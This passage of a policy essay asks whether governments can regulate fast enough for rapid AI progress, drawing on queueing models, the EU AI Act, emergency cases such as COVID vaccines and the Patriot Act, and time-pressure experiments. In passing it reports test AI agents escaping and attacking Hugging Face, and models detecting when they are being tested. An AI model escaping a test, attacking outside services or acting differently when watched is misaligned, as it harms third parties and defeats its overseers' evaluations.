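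The Yackees' results are good evidence against a general slowdown, but much weaker evidence about large, contested rules. Any binding American rule on advanced AI would be of that kind. GAO's figures show that making such rules is slow, though not whether it used to be faster. The argument about acceleration depends only on the process being slow.

### What the delays protect

Public comment takes up little of the time needed to make a rule, though it is probably the most visible source of delay. American agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for it, and 60 days is only about 4% of a four-year rulemaking. Agencies spend much of the rest studying the problem beforehand, clearing the draft with other offices and answering the comments. Comments let the people who will live under a rule tell officials what the draft has overlooked, and agencies can't ignore significant ones because they have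 to answer them.

Legal review slows the repeal of rules as well as their creation. In 1981 the American road safety agency, under a new administration, scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons. McGarity blamed this kind of scrutiny for slow rulemaking, but here it stopped a government from hurriedly abandoning a safety rule.

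Several bodies can also block a decision. An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of both the Parliament and a large majority of member governments. This requirement protects minorities from a temporary majority and makes a law harder to overturn once it has passed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy held up the AI Act by resisting binding rules on the most general models. The delay came from disagreement, as in Ogburn's case of accident compensation, rather than from a lack of time to think. When the same institutions broadly agreed on postponing the high-risk duties, they did so in eight months.

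Elections interrupt unfinished work because a new government may have other aims. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The reversal wasted much of the work behind the order, but voters would have less control over policy if new presidents couldn't revoke such orders. Elections can also hurry lawmakers. The AI Act's negotiators, for example, met their goal of finishing before the European elections of June 2024.

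Budgets let parliaments control what governments do, but also tie new work to old plans. The EU sets its spending limits seven years at a time. It set the limits for 2021 to 2027 in December 2020, four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act and two years before ChatGPT came out.

Some regulatory delay comes from a shortage of experts, and that delay protects nobody. Few people understand advanced AI models well enough to evaluate them, and AI companies can pay those people far more than a regulator can. The EU's AI Office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific adviser and can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times). Hiring more such people would speed up decisions without taking away anyone's chance to object, so it is a better first remedy than cutting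 consultation, though it would not help where the obstacle is disagreement.

### When work arrives faster than an agency can finish it

A shortage of staff does the most damage when the amount of work rises. Suppose an agency can settle 12 matters a year, or one a month on average. In a standard model of a queue, the average time from a matter's arrival to its settlement is

1 / (capacity − arrivals),

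with both rates counted per year and the answer in years. If six matters arrive each year, the average is 1/(12 − 6), or a sixth of a year. That is two months, one spent waiting and one while officials work on the matter. If 11 arrive, the average is 1/(12 − 11), a full year, of which 11 months are waiting. Arrivals have less than doubled, but the delay is six times as long. Matters arrive in irregular bunches, and an agency that is busy 11 months in 12 has hardly any slack in which to clear a bunch before the next one comes.

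The formula assumes that matters arrive at random around a steady average (a Poisson process) and that the time needed to settle them varies at random, with many short cases and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that the agency handles one matter at a time in order of arrival, that nobody withdraws, and that these conditions last long enough for the average delay to stabilize. The exact delays depend on these assumptions. If every matter took exactly one month, the average delay with 11 arrivals a year would be six and a half months instead of a year, though it would still rise steeply as arrivals approached capacity.

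If arrivals increased tenfold, from six a year to 60, as they might in the compressed century, the formula would no longer apply, because there would be no stable average. The agency would still settle 12 matters a year, so the backlog would grow by 48 a year. A matter that arrived at the end of the first year would wait about four years, and one that arrived after ten years would wait about 40. To bring the average back to two months, the agency would need to settle 66 matters a year, five and a half times as many as it does now.

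Real agencies have options that this imaginary one lacks. They can take urgent matters first, or write one general rule that settles 50 matters at once. They can also ignore a matter, which keeps the official backlog short without solving anything. If many new technologies arrive at once, regulators might therefore never examine some of them, while the average time per decision stays about the same.

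### The evidence dilemma

Regulators also have to know what they are dealing with. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an *evidence dilemma*. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks comes in slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act before it arrives may entrench useless or even harmful measures, but waiting until it is conclusive may leave people unprotected. Collingridge's dilemma was about how hard a technology becomes to change, whereas this one is also about how hard it is to get rid of a bad policy.

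The AI Act's computing-power threshold illustrates the risk of acting early. The Act places extra duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models because these models may pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The threshold made sense in 2023, when models improved largely because developers trained bigger ones on more data. Regulators could also apply it before a model had done any harm.

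Developers have since found another way to improve models, called *inference-time scaling*, in which a model uses more computing power while answering to work through intermediate steps. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. OpenAI released its first model built around the technique in September 2024, six weeks after the Act entered into force.

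Inference-time scaling makes training computation a poorer guide to what a model can do. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. The rule still catches the biggest models, but if users run this one with a hundred times as much computing power per answer, it may outperform a model above the threshold. The Act partly provides for such cases by allowing the Commission to designate a model below the threshold and to change the threshold without a new law. The Commission still has to notice the problem and decide on a better measure.

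Waiting has drawbacks too, because evidence can be out of date by the time it reaches policymakers. The safety report came out in February 2026 and drew on work published before December 2025. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could complete tasks more than twice that long with 80% reliability.

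Some of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information. They also find that tests before release are poor predictors of how a model behaves in use, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A legal duty to disclose would help with the first problem, and lawmakers could pass one long before they agree on what to restrict. Better tests require research, and legislation can't guarantee that the research will succeed.

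### What specialists expect

People who work on European AI policy mostly expect governments to fall behind. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked a panel whether AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, "resulting in regulatory gaps". Of those who answered, 45% thought this likely, 36% thought it very likely and 18% were neutral. Nobody thought it unlikely.

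The study was a *policy Delphi*, a survey in several rounds that aims to map disagreements among experts. In an ordinary Delphi study, the experts revise their answers until they converge. In April 2024 the researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Only 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, 29 different people in all. The second round had new questions, so nobody reconsidered their answers about pace.

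The 81% therefore amounts to about 18 of the 22 people in the first round, which included eight academics, seven members of think tanks and other non-profits, five policymakers and two people from industry. Those who answered may have been more worried than the roughly 180 who did not. The question also combined two claims, that AI would be too fast and that gaps would follow. The result is fair evidence that the worry is common among such specialists, but it does not measure how governments will perform.

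In the second round, 84% of the panel considered it important, and 67% very important, for the AI Office and national authorities to have enough resources for enforcement. Fewer gave that much importance to defining AI in technology-neutral terms, a method the EU favours for keeping laws from going out of date. One participant said that the AI Act had taken years to draft and that many people still considered it rushed. Another disputed that regulation always lags, arguing that a law can set out values that technologies not yet invented will have to respect.

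### Gaps that faster lawmaking would not close

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, made a related objection in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). She separated four problems that people lump together when they complain that law cannot keep up. A new technology may call for a new rule. How an existing rule applies to the technology may be unclear. A rule may cover too much or too little once people can do new things. Or a rule may be obsolete because the reason for it has gone.

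Faster lawmaking is the obvious remedy only when a needed rule doesn't exist yet, as with nudification apps before the Omnibus. The threshold for training computation is an example of her third problem, a rule that covers too little. Faster lawmaking might have produced the threshold sooner, but it would have been just as poorly suited to inference-time scaling. Amending it faster could help, provided somebody knew what should replace it.

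It is unclear how the AI Act applies in the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. The Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the AI Office's enforcement powers began three weeks later. But the agents came from a test, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers argue the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

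Pace still matters here, despite Bennett Moses's point. The Act's drafters were thinking of harm from products that companies sell, and they might have written the scope differently after a few years of watching AI agents escape from tests. Rapid change gave them less experience to draw on. But the immediate obstacle is a disputed phrase in a law that was already in force, and arguing over it also takes time. The Commission fined Google in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Google challenged the fine, and the EU's highest court did not give its final judgment until September 2024.

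## What happens when institutions do act fast?

Governments sometimes move much faster than usual. In 2020 American regulators authorised a COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and in 2001 Congress took three days to authorise a war. The premise that institutions do not speed up to match events is therefore false as a general rule, but it could still hold for an intelligence explosion, depending on what made those quick decisions possible and how well they turned out.

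### A vaccine in eleven months

Developing a vaccine usually takes about ten years or longer, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2020). Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the new virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose on 16 March. Moderna and Pfizer, which was working with BioNTech, both began large trials on 27 July to test whether their vaccines worked. Pfizer announced success on 9 November and Moderna a week later. The FDA authorised the two vaccines for emergency use on 11 and 18 December.

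Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people in its COVID-19 vaccine trial and Moderna about 30,000, and each gave half of its volunteers a placebo. In Pfizer's final count, 162 people in the placebo group had caught COVID-19, compared with eight in the vaccinated group. Since the groups were about the same size, the vaccine had prevented 1 − 8/162, or about 95%, of cases. The trials produced results quickly partly because the virus was spreading quickly. Such a trial ends when enough volunteers have fallen ill, so a trial for a rarer disease could have taken years however well the companies organised the work.

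The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, was a partnership between the health and defence departments that began in May 2020 and backed six vaccines of three different types. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the companies saved time in 2020 by overlapping the stages of their trials. Normally they would test a vaccine for safety on fewer than 100 people, then on up to several hundred, then on thousands, studying each set of results before paying for the next stage. One company told GAO it reviewed its middle-stage data in three weeks instead of the usual six months. Every company still tried its vaccine on a small group before starting a large trial.

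Companies also began mass production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The government carried much of the financial risk and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have gone unused, so early production risked money but not patients' health. Regulators also saved time through *rolling review*, reading laboratory and manufacturing data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

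Much of the science behind the vaccines was older than the pandemic. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA, the genetic material in both vaccines, so that the body's defences would tolerate it better. Other researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and knew how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines copy. One company already had more than ten animal safety studies of earlier vaccines built by the same method. The FDA had been able to authorise products in an emergency since 2004. A country facing an unfamiliar kind of threat could not count on having similar research or legal powers in place.

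Haste left some questions about dosing unanswered. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the smallest effective dose, so it chose one that people tolerated and that had the best chance of working. The trials also could not show how well a single dose protected people. That mattered when doses were scarce and officials had to decide whether to give two doses to some people or one dose to twice as many.

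*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is partly right to complain about the FDA's schedule. There were 31 days between Pfizer's announcement and the advisory meeting. Pfizer used the first 11 to finish collecting safety data, because the FDA wanted at least two months of follow-up for half the volunteers, and then applied on 20 November. FDA staff spent the remaining 20 days checking the trial data themselves, which would have taken some time even without a public meeting. Britain's regulator, which had been reviewing the data in instalments since October, authorised the vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA.

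The American procedure probably delayed authorisation by about nine days. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 by then, so the delay was serious, but an earlier authorisation would have protected few of them at first because most people were waiting for manufacturers rather than for the FDA. The first American shipment held about 2.9 million doses. By the end of January companies had released 63.7 million doses towards a goal of 300 million, and one factory was waiting four to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week.

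Monitoring continued after the vaccines went into use. Within weeks, doctors' reports showed 11.1 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's, and the FDA issued advice on who should avoid them. In April 2021 it recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a rare blood clot among nearly seven million recipients. The temporary partnership behind Warp Speed dissolved on 31 December 2021 and left its work to the health department (Inside Government Contracts, *New GAO Report HHS Faces Outstanding Issues as It Assumes Vaccine Responsibilities*, 2022).

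### Two laws after 11 September 2001

On 12 September 2001, the day after terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, the White House sent Congress a draft law on the use of force. Grimmett (2006) explains in *Authorization For Use Of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* that party leaders negotiated the text themselves, so no committee examined it or wrote a report. The Senate passed it by 98 to none on the morning of 14 September, and the House by 420 to one that night. President Bush signed it on 18 September.

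Even in two days, Congress removed the most sweeping part of the White House's request, a power "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". That would have let the president attack almost anyone without returning to Congress. Legislators limited the law to those who had planned, committed or aided the attacks, or who had harboured the people responsible. But the House rejected a proposal to make the president report every 60 days on his use of the law, and the law had no expiry date. The Senate had agreed to hold no more votes until the following Wednesday, so any change by the House would have delayed the law for days.

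Later presidents used the law far more widely than its wording might suggest. It permits force against those whom the president "determines" were responsible, and successive administrations read it as also covering "associated forces", a phrase it does not contain. Bomboy (2026), in *Looking Back*, cites a Brown University count of at least 22 countries where presidents had acted under the law by 2021. Recent uses include strikes in Nigeria on ISIS, a group that split from al-Qaeda in 2014. The government also relied on the law to hold prisoners at Guantanamo Bay and, as Grimmett notes, to defend electronic surveillance done without the usual approval from a special court.

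Correction came slowly. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that an American citizen held under the 2001 law must be able to contest his detention, and in 2006 that the military commissions set up to try prisoners were unlawful. Congress repealed the authorisations for the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003 in December 2025, but the 2001 law was still in force in September 2026, five years after American troops left Afghanistan. Repealing it might not restrain presidents much, since they also claim powers directly under the Constitution, as the president did for recent military action against Iran.

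The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened police and surveillance powers, took longer. President Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. It drew partly on proposals that Congress had declined to pass in the 1990s. A House committee had unanimously approved a more cautious bill, but House leaders replaced it before the full chamber voted.

One provision, Section 215, shows how a small change in wording can have large effects years later. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) explains that intelligence investigators could previously demand records from only four kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms, and had to give specific reasons for suspecting the person concerned. Section 215 let them seek "any tangible thing" for an investigation without giving such reasons. Congress later required the records to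 be relevant. In 2006 the surveillance court secretly accepted that nearly all American telephone records were relevant, and the National Security Agency (NSA) collected them in bulk.

The public learned of the NSA's bulk collection of U.S. phone records through a leak in 2013. An independent oversight board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014) reports. Three of the board's five members also concluded that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. Two federal appeals courts held that the programme was likely illegal, according to the campaign group EFF.

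Congress had given Section 215 and some other powers *sunset clauses*, which end a law on a set date, initially 31 December 2005, unless legislators renew it. Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 temporary provisions permanent in 2006, and extended Section 215 at least eight times before letting it expire. The early renewals did little to expose the telephone programme, because most legislators did not know what the government was doing. After the leak, the expiry date gave opponents leverage. The powers lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress revived them until 2019 with new limits on bulk collection.

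*Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) reports that the narrower telephone programme that followed produced one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. After a last short extension, Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020. According to a letter from the Department of Justice, the law then reverted to its wording of 25 October 2001, the day before the Patriot Act, with exceptions for investigations already under way. A sunset clause did eventually remove a power that Congress had granted in a hurry, but this took more than 18 years and required a leak.

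### The 2008 bank rescue

The American bank rescue of 2008 is harder to judge. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and lenders stopped trusting one another. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft asking for $700 billion to buy mortgage investments nobody else wanted. The draft barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House rejected a revised bill on 29 September, share prices fell about 7% that day, and Congress passed another version on 3 October.

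Two weeks of argument improved the law. Congress removed the ban on court review, released the money in instalments, and set up a special inspector general and an oversight panel. The Treasury's draft had already limited the spending power to two years.

The Treasury almost immediately abandoned its main plan to buy mortgage investments, because pricing them would have taken too long. On 14 October it announced that it would buy shares in banks instead. It could do so because the law defined what it could buy very broadly and because staff had listed share purchases as an option in an outline plan that April. The same broad definition allowed President Bush to lend carmakers some of the bank rescue money in December, after a bill to lend them money failed in the Senate.

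Most banks repaid the government more than they had received, and the Congressional Budget Office later put the net cost of the whole programme at about $31 billion. Supporters credit it with helping to stop a panic that could have closed sound businesses along with reckless banks. Critics reply that the central bank's emergency loans and government guarantees may have done more, that the rescue led large banks to expect another, and that homeowners got far less help. The low final cost doesn't show which side is right, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law. The episode does show that officials can change a rushed programme within days if they see that the first plan won't work.

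### Fast decisions in computer firms

Institutions can decide quickly without thinking less. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied eight American microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when the industry was changing rapidly. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of each top management team and reconstructed ten large decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. Four firms took between six weeks and four months over each decision, and the other four took between six and 18 months.

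The fast firms used as much information as the slow ones, and often more, but it was of a different kind. Their managers followed cash, orders, stock and competitors' moves weekly or even daily. Managers at one slow firm, which Eisenhardt calls Omicron, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. Managers who already know the state of their business have less to find out when they have to make a decision.

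Fast firms also weighed more alternatives, and weighed them simultaneously. When Zap, another of her pseudonyms, needed cash, it negotiated with several possible partners while also looking into bank loans, venture capital and a public share offering. Its preferred partner withdrew, but it quickly reached a deal with its second choice, and the whole decision took three months. Presidential, a slow firm, explored a single product idea for nine months, and when that failed it needed another five months to find a replacement. Warp Speed similarly backed six vaccines at once, so it did not have to start again when some fell behind.

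Chief executives at the fast firms consulted the whole team but relied most on one or two experienced advisers. They sought agreement, but if the team couldn't reach it, the chief executive and the manager most concerned decided. Governments can copy the weekly figures and the parallel plans more easily than this way of settling disagreements, because a president can't simply overrule a legislature.

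The fast firms generally did better afterwards, and one of the slow firms went bankrupt. But Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance tenuous, and a study of eight firms can't separate the effect of decision speed from that of other differences between them. A failing company, for example, may decide slowly because its managers are already quarrelling over bad news. She also warns that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might have fatal results. In a 1991 follow-up, Judge and Miller found that weighing many alternatives at once went with faster decisions in every setting they examined, but that speed went with better performance only in fast-changing settings. Later findings conflict, and Shepherd (2020) cites research in which fast decisions harmed new ventures and even led to bankruptcy. The finding about alternatives therefore looks better supported than the claim that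 faster decisions improve performance.

### What made some fast decisions sound

Five conditions seem to matter: a narrow goal, existing legal authority, preparation, quick feedback, and a way to stop or reverse the action. The government cases met them to different degrees.

| | COVID-19 vaccines | 2001 war authorisation | Patriot Act | Bank rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Safe vaccines that prevent one disease | Defeat those behind the attacks and prevent more | Prevent terrorism | Stop a banking panic |
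| Legal authority | Existed since 2004 | Needed a new law | Needed a new law | Mostly needed a new law |
| Preparation | Decades of research | Little | Earlier proposals | Outline plan from April |
| Feedback | Weeks or months | Years, through courts | Years, after a leak | Days or weeks |
| Way back | Stop using a vaccine | Repeal | Expiry dates on some powers | Repayment and an end date |

Vaccine scientists had prepared methods in advance, but they still had to test them on thousands of people. The officials who revived old surveillance proposals for the Patriot Act faced no comparable test, so preparation was not enough. Existing authority helped the FDA for a similar reason, because legislators had decided before the crisis what evidence an emergency authorisation would need and nobody had to write the standard during it.

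A narrow goal makes feedback easier to get. Within four months, Pfizer's trial showed whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. No comparable measurement could show that a surveillance programme had prevented terrorism, or that a war against terrorists was over. Many of the choices that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from an intelligence explosion, such as what legal status to give digital minds, are more like the Patriot Act. A government could make them quickly, but it would have no trial result to show whether it had chosen well.

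Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions are necessary. They are also all famous, so they leave out quick decisions that worked or failed without much notice. In a less famous vaccination campaign in 1976, the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against swine flu in ten weeks because it feared a pandemic. The goal was narrow and the method familiar, but the pandemic never came. Doctors noticed unusually many cases of a paralysing nerve disorder, and the government stopped the campaign that December. The conditions did not prevent a mistaken decision, but quick feedback and the ability to stop limited the harm.

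### One emergency at a time

Each of these emergencies also had the government's attention largely to itself. Congress's work on the pandemic overshadowed the expiry of Section 215 in March 2020, according to *Government FISA Authorities Sunset* (2020), an article from the law firm Wiley. Emergencies can also compete for supplies. By December 2020 officials had given 18 vaccine supply contracts priority under a law that lets the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. Priority speeds up one programme by delaying something else, so it would have helped much less if ten programmes had needed the same materials.

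The compressed century would make such clashes common. Warp Speed and its successor ran for about 19 and a half months. Suppose a country needs a programme on that scale once every ten years on average, and that emergencies arrive independently at random. The chance that another emergency begins before the first programme ends is 1 − e^(−19.5/120), or about 15%. If emergencies come ten times as often, one a year on average, and each programme still takes as long, the chance rises to 1 − e^(−19.5/12), or about 80%. Separate agencies could run some of these programmes side by side, as health and banking regulators already could, but the same Congress would have to debate the laws and funding for all of them.

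## Do people take greater risks when they have less time?

Hurried people make more mistakes, but experiments have not shown that they generally take greater risks. Some studies find more gambling under time pressure, and others find more caution. The results depend partly on whether researchers compare hurried people with people choosing at their usual pace or with people forced to wait. The third premise of the argument about speed was that having less time makes decisions worse or riskier, and the laboratory evidence is much stronger for "worse" than for "riskier".

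### Seven seconds or a wait

*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with about 1,700 people, including students in Sweden and Austria and a general sample of American adults. Each person chose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and a gamble with even odds. An Austrian student, for example, might choose between €4 for certain and a 50% chance of €10. In a second set of choices, the same sums were losses, so the student would choose between losing €4 for certain and a 50% chance of losing €10.

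The researchers randomly told some people to answer within seven seconds and made others wait before answering, for seven seconds in Sweden and the United States and 20 in Austria. According to prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, people tend to play safe when they stand to gain and gamble when they stand to lose. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this pattern.

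The combined results matched that expectation. People under time pressure gambled on 53.3% of the choices about losses, compared with 45.6% for people who had to wait. On choices about gains, people under pressure gambled less often, 60.8% of the time compared with 67.3%. The difference for losses appeared in all four experiments. The difference for gains was less reliable and did not appear in the second Austrian experiment.

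That experiment also had a third group, who could take as long as they liked. Faced with losses, they gambled 45.4% of the time, about as often as the hurried group (45.3%), while those who had to wait gambled only 39.5% of the time. The enforced wait had made people more cautious, but the deadline had made no difference. This is evidence for making people pause before they gamble to avoid a loss. Some laws already require pauses. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, 2017) mentions cooling-off periods that let shoppers cancel a purchase, and waiting periods between filing for divorce and the decree, which researchers have found to lower the divorce rate.

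The effect on people's taste for risk was also small. Kirchler and his colleagues fitted a model in which the pain of losing z dollars grows as z^γ, where a γ below 1 means that each further dollar hurts less than the one before. An even chance of losing $10 then feels as bad as a certain loss of

10 × 0.5^(1/γ) dollars.

They estimated γ at 0.848 for people who waited and 0.769 for people in a hurry. At these values, people who waited would pay up to $4.42 to avoid the gamble, which loses $5 on average, and people in a hurry would pay up to $4.06.

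### An experiment with the opposite result

In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011) gave 176 students in Amsterdam either four seconds or a minute for each choice. When choosing between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss, students with a minute gambled 53.3% of the time and those with four seconds 39.9%. Time pressure hardly affected their choices about gains. The published version, *Tempus fugit* (2013), added a second experiment and reached the same conclusions.

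The two teams made different comparisons. The Amsterdam students who had a minute typically took about six seconds, so they were choosing at their own pace. Kirchler's seven-second limit would have hurried few of them, and his gambles were simpler. His main result therefore largely reflects the effect of waiting, while Kocher's reflects the effect of a deadline tight enough to make people rush. Kirchler and his colleagues add that the other team's samples were small, and that complicated gambles and a four-second limit may have produced more errors.

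Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, gave each of 40 Canadian students a separate time limit based on the student's own speed during practice. They predicted that time pressure would make the students gamble more when facing losses, but the students gambled less.

| Experiment | Limit for hurried group | Compared with | Gambles over gains | Gambles over losses |
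|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchler and colleagues, all four experiments | 7 seconds | Enforced wait | 67.3% → 60.8% | 45.6% → 53.3% |
| Kirchler and colleagues, second Austrian experiment | 7 seconds | No limit | 64.1% → 59.5% | 45.4% → 45.3% |
| Kocher and colleagues, gambles equal on average to the sure amount | 4 seconds | 60 seconds | 26.1% → 28.3% | 53.3% → 39.9% |
| Wegier and Spaniol | Set for each person | Low pressure | 34% → 40% | 38% → 32% |

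*The second figure in each pair is for hurried people.*

None of these experiments shows people gambling more to avoid a loss when hurried than when unhurried. Wegier and Spaniol saw more risk-taking over gains under time pressure, but that increase could easily be chance. Saqib and Chan, however, argue in *Time Pressure Reverses Risk Preferences* that hurry has opposite effects on risk-taking over gains and losses. They think hurried people focus on the largest possible gain or loss and treat it as more likely than it is, so they take more risks over gains and fewer over losses.

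The Amsterdam experiment also included choices that mixed gains and losses, which are closer to what people fear from hurried leaders. In one choice, the first option would lose either €14 or €11. The second would probably lose €17 but had a 15% chance of winning €8. It was €1.80 worse on average but offered the only chance of a gain. Across choices of this kind, hurried students took the gamble about 25 percentage points more often. But when only one option contained a possible loss, they avoided that option about 17 points more often, even though it paid more on average.

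Kocher and his colleagues suggest that hurried people focus on their chance of at least breaking even. If so, the same person may become more cautious or more reckless depending on the options, and recklessness is most likely when every safe option means a loss. Half the students also saw each option's average payoff. When the options mixed possible gains and losses, this made them more likely to choose the one that paid more on average, with no clear sign that it helped less under time pressure. Calculations done in advance may therefore be useful even when there is no time to do them on the spot.

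### What 213 results add up to

Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024) collected 213 results from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people, in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* Time pressure was associated with more risk-taking in 38.5% of the results (about 82) and less in 61.5% (about 131). (Consumer Researcher's summary of the article, under the same title, reverses the two percentages.) These figures give only the direction of each result, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a general rule that people take greater risks when they have less time.

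Belli and colleagues then looked for *moderators*, features of a study that change the result. One was the comparison group. Studies that compared time pressure with no pressure found more risk-taking than studies that compared heavy pressure with light pressure. Consumer Researcher explains that when people already under some pressure are put under more, they rely more on negative information and so become more careful.

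Hurried people also took fewer risks when they read the odds than when they learned them by trial and error, and fewer when the outcomes were losses rather than gains. They took fewer risks when the time limit was vague rather than definite, and when studies asked them to make an actual choice instead of measuring their attitude to risk.

Several of these features are typical of a political crisis. Leaders read about their options in briefings, mostly face losses, often don't know exactly how long they have, and must actually choose. If the moderators worked the same way for them, pressure would make leaders less inclined to gamble than most people in these experiments. But this compares different kinds of decision, so it doesn't show that a hurried leader takes fewer risks than an unhurried one.

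The findings on culture are less convincing. Consumer Researcher reports that hurried people follow prospect theory in countries such as India, where many worry about economic security, and do the reverse in countries such as the United States. But Kirchler's hurried Americans gambled more over losses than Americans who had to wait (62.8% against 54.0%), the pattern prospect theory predicts. The enforced wait may explain the disagreement, as it may explain Kocher's results.

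### More appetite for risk, or more mistakes?

In Olschewski and Rieskamp's *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (2021), 43 current and former students took more risks when they had less time. They made the same 120 choices twice, once with 30 seconds for each choice and once with two seconds. In a statistical model, the increase came mainly from less consistent choices, with no systematic change in the students' liking for risk. Inconsistency can increase risk taking because a person choosing at random between a safe option and a gamble would gamble half the time. If people normally gamble on 40% of choices, carelessness alone could raise the figure to 45%, which an observer might mistake for a greater liking for risk.

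The same confusion occurs in research on intelligence. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, warn that most tests of risk-taking count random choices as a taste for risk. Lin and Jia (2023), in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, found that 38 Chinese students chose the larger of two bets most often when they had one second and least often when they had three. Both bets had equal chances of winning and losing, so neither was better on average. It is hard to tell whether students with only one second to press a key wanted more risk or were just rushing.

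Error alone does not explain the results, because it normally pulls choices towards 50%, and in Amsterdam gambling over losses fell from 53.3% to 39.9%, which is further from 50%. Kirchler and his colleagues estimated errors and preferences separately and found that both differed between hurried people and people who had to wait. Between 17% and 29% of the hurried people contradicted themselves, compared with between 3% and 15% of those who had to wait. An example of a contradiction is taking a sure €4 over a gamble and then preferring the same gamble to a sure €5.

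Psychologists often use the *drift diffusion model* to describe why faster decisions contain more errors. A person weighing two options keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at zero. On average the total moves towards the right answer at a speed called the drift, v, but it also wobbles at random, by an amount s. The person chooses the right option if the total reaches a threshold of +a first, and the wrong one if it reaches −a first. This gives

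error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from zero towards one as the number in brackets grows. Decision time here leaves out the time needed to read the question and press a button.

With drift and noise both set to 1, the results are:

| Threshold | Mean decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
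| 2 | 1.93 | 2% |

A person who lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.5 takes about 70% less time to decide and makes more than twice as many mistakes. If the safe option is right, they gamble 27% of the time instead of 12%, even though their taste for risk hasn't changed. If the gamble is right, they take it 73% of the time instead of 88%. Hurry would therefore shift a government's choices toward the wrong option, making it look more reckless in the first case and more timid in the second.

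The model also shows why unfamiliar problems, where the evidence is less clear, need more time. If the evidence is half as clear, the drift is 0.5. To keep errors at 12%, the person has to double the threshold to 2, which quadruples the mean decision time from 0.76 to 3.05. So a new technology could cause trouble even if it left officials as much time for each decision as before. But the model assumes that useful evidence keeps arriving, and nobody has measured the model's quantities for a cabinet.

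### From students to leaders

A student with seven seconds can only read some numbers and react to them, while a government with seven days can ask for more information, draft other options and find out what an opponent wants. Shortening the government's deadline to one day would mostly reduce how much of this it could do, and no experiment with gambles measures that loss.

The way people cope with time pressure probably carries over best. In their review, Spiliopoulos and Ortmann find broad agreement that hurried people gather less information, take it in faster and concentrate on a few features of each option. In their own experiments, hurried players of simple strategic games relied more on rules such as choosing the best reply to an opponent who moves at random. That rule ignores the opponent's reasons for acting, which could be dangerous in dealings between governments. The review also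 cites studies in which people behaved differently because they wrongly believed they were short of time. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to move may therefore decide as badly as one with a real deadline.

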